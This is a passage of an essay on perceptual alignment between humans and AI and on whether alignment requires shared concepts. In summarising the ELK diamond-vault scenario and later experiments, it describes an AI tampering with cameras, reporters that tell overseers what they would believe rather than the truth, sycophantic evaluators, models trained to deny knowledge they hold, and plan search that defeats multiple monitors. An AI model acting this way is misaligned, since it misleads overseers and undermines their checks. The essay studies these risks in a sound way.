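A picture can also be ambiguous without being distorted, as in the old drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 pictures by blending the two concepts in different proportions. People had to answer "duck" or "rabbit". For eight image classifiers, the researchers compared the total probability of all the duck categories with that of all the rabbit categories.

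They then estimated the blend at which each observer would answer "rabbit" half the time, which would be 0.5 for an unbiased observer. People were closer to 0.5, while the classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier and, in most cases, more abruptly. A second set of pictures, which blended elephants and rabbits, gave similar results with smaller biases.

The midpoint is halfway between two text representations in CLIP, the model that guided the image generator, so the picture there may not be equally duck and rabbit. The results are therefore better evidence that people and classifiers differ than of which group is biased. The researchers don't know whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from oddities of generated pictures. A network designed to imitate the visual cortex was no closer to people than the other classifiers were.

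### Training on human similarity judgements

If training causes some of these differences, different training should reduce them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested this in *Nature*. They started from an existing collection of 4.7 million judgements, in which 12,340 people had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They then proceeded in four steps:

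1. They adjusted the representations of a large vision model to predict these choices, including how uncertain people were. This model became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher to sort about 1.3 million other photographs into 500 groups.
3. They drew 10 million sets of three, usually two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each choice.
4. They trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities.

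The probabilities come from the similarities between representations. Suppose a model gives lizard and fern a similarity of 2, lizard and dog 1, and dog and fern 0. The chance that it pairs the lizard with the fern, leaving the dog as the odd one out, is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%. One of the models placed lizards near plants because of their similar colours, textures and backgrounds, but after the training it placed them near other animals.

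The researchers tested the models on new human judgements of three kinds. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| The three pictures | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gain was in broad distinctions, where one model had done little better than guessing. The models could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the correct answer was the majority's choice. If 70% of people choose one picture, 20% another and 10% the third, two random people agree only 54% of the time, but a model that always chooses the first picture matches the majority every time. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad distinctions,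 its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

Training on human judgements improved models' predictions of those judgements, as expected, but it also improved their performance on other tasks. When models had to learn categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify. So the human arrangement contained useful information that ordinary training had missed, which counts against the view that better models were already converging on it.

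Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgements have flaws and may differ between cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. Their models also ignore context. For example, the dog looks like the odd one out among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, but people who also see a picture of a deer choose the canoe. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let a context picture change the similarities between the other pictures, which improved prediction of such choices by up to 15%.

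The training objective can affect how closely a network resembles people, even without human judgements. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied the balance between learning to label pictures and learning which pictures are likely to occur. On all six comparisons with people, including error consistency and reliance on shape, a mixture of the two resembled people more than either extreme did.

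### What agreement would show

Even strong agreement between models would not prove that they had found the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light, that doesn't determine whether it represents dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". Two models that both responded this way would match perfectly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share structure, but argues that the Platonic explanation for this is unclear and unmotivated.

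Comparing networks on ordinary photographs also doesn't test whether they agree on unusual inputs. Two networks could give every photograph the same neighbours and still differ completely in which noise patterns they treat as a bear, as model metamers show.

Shared data is a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. People decide what to photograph, put the subject in the middle of the frame and write captions about what interests them. Models that learn from these pictures and captions could become similar because they learn from the same human choices, whether or not the structure of the world leads to one representation. Usama and Chang cite research by Li and colleagues (2025) that identifies overlapping datasets and tasks as causes of convergence. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed the effect directly in an experiment where models became much more similar to each other after learning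 from the same human judgements.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that what a system is made of doesn't matter, because the models in these comparisons all run on digital chips. Only the comparisons with people and brains involve a different material, and they show partial agreement, mostly on broad categories. The remaining disagreement is not good evidence that the material matters either, because Muttenthaler and colleagues, and Chang Ortega and colleagues, made networks more like people by changing only the training.

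A better test of the hypothesis would use data that people had not selected or described, such as recordings from a robot that explores by itself using touch and an event camera. If its representations resembled those of people and of models trained on photographs, shared human choices could not explain the resemblance. If they differed, researchers would still have to determine whether the robot's sensors, experience or tasks caused the difference.

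## Whether alignment requires shared concepts

People use their own concepts to tell an AI system what they want. A passenger who tells a self-driving car not to hit anyone assumes that its software represents people much as the passenger does. Alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, seems to depend on such assumptions. If networks and people agree mostly on broad categories, as the convergence measurements suggest, the instruction might not have its intended effect.

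The argument that differences in perception endanger alignment has five steps:

1. People specify goals in human concepts, such as "person" or "safe".
2. A system can pursue a goal only through its own model of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips, whose model of the world must include paperclips.
3. A system with a different ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world, may have nothing that matches the human concept.
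4. Training then rewards any internal feature that gives the same answers as the human concept on the training examples.
5. In new situations the feature and the concept come apart, and the system competently pursues the wrong thing.

Zebra-crossing stripes are a feature of this kind, and a braking network might rely on them instead of on pedestrians. If 99% of the pedestrians in the training pictures are on zebra crossings, a network that does so will detect 99% of them, but it will miss half the pedestrians on a road where half of them cross elsewhere.

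The claim that most needs evidence is that capable systems will have no equivalent of the human concepts that matter. Differences in perception do not establish this, since a blind person and a sighted driver detect pedestrians in different ways but mean the same thing by "pedestrian". Adversarial examples and metamers show that networks and people disagree about unusual pictures, but they do not show whether more capable systems will move closer to human concepts or further away.

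### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the world itself leads different minds to similar concepts. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan summarise his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

The reasoning starts with a box of gas, which contains far more molecules than anyone could track. Their collisions quickly scramble the details of their motion, but a few quantities stay the same, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. These are enough for most predictions, so any system that predicts the gas well benefits from using them, whatever it is made of. The hypothesis extends this to everyday objects. The concept "car", for example, is roughly a short summary of most of what matters about a car from across the street.

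There is good scientific support for the existence of such summaries, but it is less certain that human concepts match them or that very different systems would learn the same ones. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, although their brains were like ours. "Justice" may be less natural than "tree", because it depends on human instincts and history as well as on the things it describes. Jenner and colleagues criticise the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

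*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that the answer depends on the type of concept. Perceptual concepts such as "dog" and "round" would probably stay close to ours even in very advanced systems, because there may be no better way to identify dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, just as physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter while people still have much the same concept of a dog as the Greeks did.

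Training a network to predict well does not always lead it to use the features people use. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, patterns that people cannot see also predicted whether a photograph showed a dog. A network may therefore share the human category of pedestrian and still recognise pedestrians in a way that fails unexpectedly.

### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, is much more pessimistic about it than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth looks for one small difference in belief that would explain most of their other disagreements. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

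Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view on this a 10–20% chance of being basically correct, but says that if it is, a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate. In that case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal terms would be very long, so training would need great precision to instil it. As a crude illustration, suppose that training gets each element of the translation right 99.9% of the time and that a single error spoils the whole. A translation with 100 elements would succeed 90% of the time, but one with 10,000 elements would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Real concepts can probably tolerate some errors, but longer translations would still be harder to get right.

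Yudkowsky's reply to the post is milder than his 2022 statement. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours noticeably where they only predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if it had thoughts about electrons. He expects a weaker match for concepts about actions, and the weakest for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might lack the concept "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. He puts human values in this last group, along with corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

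Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, argues that an AI that predicts people well would represent their values, including values they profess but do not live by. Similarly, someone who wants to predict students' mistakes on a mathematics problem benefits from knowing the right answer. The argument is plausible for systems that learn from human behaviour. But a system could use its model of human values to predict people without pursuing those values.

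Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, even if the translation is short. He guesses that this doubt accounts for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect such training to work either. So both think shared concepts would not be enough for alignment, and they mainly disagree about whether an AI will have suitable concepts to aim at.

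### Human data and human-like minds

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may make them less alien than the argument assumes. To predict text well, a network has to infer something about the thoughts behind it, much as a vision network can infer solid shapes from flat photographs. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the stronger claim that learning a human language means acquiring the concepts it expresses.

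However, people leave much of what they think unwritten, and fluent language doesn't show which concepts produced it. A commenter on Wentworth's post compares an AI to an actor who can play a serial killer convincingly without understanding the urge to kill. A model can also pick up traits from text in which readers find no trace of them, an effect called subliminal learning. Human-like concepts don't guarantee good behaviour either, since a con artist understands trust as well as his victims do and uses that understanding to deceive them.

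The anthropomorphic AI dilemma is the argument that AI poses problems whether or not it resembles people. Resemblance here means sharing the mechanisms behind human abilities, rather than having human emotions or tastes. If an AI as capable as people works internally as they do, engineers could scale it up quickly by running many copies and letting them share ideas, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. If it works very differently, people cannot use their familiarity with their own minds to understand its plans.

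An AI could resemble people only to some degree or in some respects, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. An AI could also behave predictably for reasons other than similarity to people. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it, although few everyday decisions can be checked this way.

Researchers can already make some networks perceive more as people do by training them on adversarial examples or, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, on human similarity judgements. Either method could make a self-driving car safer. But the experiments tested perception, not whether a system answers honestly or exploits flaws in its reward. A more direct test would be to train two agents that differ only in how human-like their visual representations are, and compare how often each exploits such flaws.

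### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to follow. The AI chooses its actions as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera's pictures and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
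2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating, and carries them out.

Some actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Suppose the best real defence keeps the diamond on screen 95% of the time, while a photograph of the diamond fixed over the lens does so 99.9% of the time. The AI ranks plans by how the result will look, so it will choose the photograph even if it has no wish to deceive.

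The predictor can foresee the video only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened. This training could produce either of two reporters:

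- A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's internal state *z*, and gives the answer *f*(*z*).
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video *v* and knowing the actions *a*, and gives the answer *h*(*v*, *a*).

The translator, *f*(*z*), and the simulator, *h*(*v*, *a*), give the same answer in every training case that people label correctly, so the training gives no reason to prefer the translator. If the AI steals the diamond without leaving any sign that a person would notice, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, while the simulator answers "yes".

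Human labeling mistakes make training more likely to produce the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect translator loses reward on those 50, while a perfect simulator loses none. Rewarding answers that look right to people can therefore teach a system to report what people would believe.

This problem gets worse when the person and the predictor use different concepts. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translating between these is fairly simple, because the reporter can search the points for the diamond. If the predictor represented only atoms, or used no concepts that people recognise, *f* could become longer than *h*, and a preference for simple solutions would favour the simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes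 mapping between the two models of the world as the core difficulty.

But training could produce the simulator even if the predictor had exactly our concept of a diamond. Shared concepts would make honest answers easier to learn but wouldn't ensure that training rewards them. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether matching the ontologies was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests remedies by looking for any case in which each would fail. In one remedy, a person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that other people would miss, and then supplies the correct answers. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could instead simulate a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might invent. That reporter would pass the training and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

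The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, based on pairs of worlds that produce the same video, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But this might also reward a reporter that varies its answers with something irrelevant, such as the temperature of a wall.

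All these failures are hypothetical. The method shows that nobody has ruled out the human simulator, but it doesn't show how often real training would produce one.

### Tests on language models

Experiments since 2021 suggest that the problem is at least partly real. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

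An alternative is to avoid human labels. A statement and its opposite cannot both be true, so researchers can search a model's internal activity for a pattern that assigns confident, opposite scores to the two. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that methods without human labels can match or exceed human supervision, even for training a general-purpose assistant.

Features other than truth can also pass such a consistency test. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The character's agreement also differs between the two solutions, so a method can detect that instead of the truth. The methods did worst when the added feature was most prominent in the model. With political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning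 even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

No method worked reliably, including those trained on easy problems with known answers, and combining methods helped only partly. This is discouraging for the diamond vault problem, because a model trained on human writing may well have a prominent feature for what a person would believe.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model how reliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, the model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned *s*, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented the evaluator's suggestibility, or how easily it could be misled. The prompt described this suggestibility. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level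 the model had never encountered.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show how much the runs differed. Six of the nine runs with correct descriptions learned to respond strongly to them, and the other three remained sycophantic. The task was also easier than the vault problem. Whenever *s* was below 1, honesty already earned more reward than agreement, so the model only had to extend a pattern seen in training. In the vault problem, people can't provide examples that correctly reward reports of tampering they cannot detect.

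The same researchers trained another model on politically slanted articles, which lowered its score for even-handedness from 82.0% to 49.8%. Labelling the slant raised the score only to 64.8%.

Methods for extracting hidden knowledge from a model are easier to test when researchers already know what the hidden knowledge is. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective techniques supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which often revealed the secret. But these secrets were easy to state in ordinary words, so the experiments don't test the techniques on knowledge that has no simple human translation.

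### Instruments and animals

One objection to the claim that alignment requires shared concepts is that people already rely on perception they don't share. Airport staff trust dogs to smell explosives, and doctors trust scanners that detect signals humans can't sense. People can use a dog's sense of smell without knowing its concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes how ambiguous those concepts are, using the example of whether a dog even has a representation of a human being.

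These cases work because people can find out the answer another way. Suppose a trainer hides explosives in 20 of 200 suitcases. A dog finds 18 of them and gives false alarms on 9 of the other 180. If one real suitcase in 10,000 contains explosives, among a million suitcases the dog will find 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and react to about 50,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 500 is correct, but the dog is still useful because staff can open the suitcases. They also know from the trial that it will miss about one dangerous suitcase in ten.

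People usually also understand the physics of their instruments. An engineer who knows how a thermometer works can predict when its reading will be wrong, such as when it hangs in direct sunlight. People have no such theory of a dog's nose, so they depend more on trials.

Trials can mislead too. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, but it was responding to small, unconscious movements by the questioner. People rewarded the horse when its answer matched what they believed, so it learned something close to human simulation. Testing it with questioners who didn't know the answers exposed the mistake, because it usually failed. The same precaution works for machines if someone else knows the correct answer.

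The comparison therefore applies well to narrow tasks with known outcomes. For example, a hospital can check a network's diagnosis against a later biopsy, whatever features the network used. The comparison applies less well when the outcome appears only years later, or when people can't agree on what counts as success.

A check also fails if the system's search works against it. A dog doesn't compare millions of plans to find one that will satisfy its handler, as an AI system might. Suppose one plan in 1,000 fools a camera, and three cameras fail independently. Only one plan in a billion then fools all three, so this will almost never happen by accident. But a search through a billion plans has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that fools all three, and the system may rate that plan highly. Christiano and colleagues accept that extra sensors are sensible, but they consider it dangerous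 to depend on adding ever more of them to guard against the AI itself.

### Humans aligned with ants

Even a perfect check requires people to know what they are checking for. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts, and describes the results in seven short fictional memoirs:

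| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, with no wider study of the world | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans don't know why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies | They farm anteaters so that they can kill more of them |
| Study disease in their free time but act as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
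| Give the ants information but never intervene | The ants learn where food is but cannot grasp infection |
| Act only in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away but cannot use an antifungal |
| Protect the ants without changing their hills or surroundings | They fill other planets with laboratories, while the ants stay on Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood more | A council argues over whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

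The ants' main problem is that they lack concepts, more than that their senses are limited. Humans can tell them where food is, much as an infrared camera can show a driver where a pedestrian is, but no instrument can give an ant the concept of infection. Strict limits on the humans prevent them from helping. Looser limits allow anteater farms, which the ants could never have thought to forbid, and leave humans to decide what the ants would want about things the ants cannot understand. Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaningful answer.

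The ant analogy depends on the gap being unbridgeable. People have language and science and can learn concepts their ancestors lacked, so they may be able to follow a superior AI's explanations much further than ants could follow ours. Conitzer thinks there are probably limits, and suggests that people's difficulty understanding quantum physics intuitively may be a sign of them.

Conitzer does not conclude that alignment is hopeless. Many current methods may suit AI that surpasses people only in certain abilities, or that imitates them well without deep understanding. Such systems could still be very dangerous. For an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, he thinks much would depend on whether there are moral facts it could discover for itself. If there are none, it would have to rely on human concepts in situations those concepts never covered.
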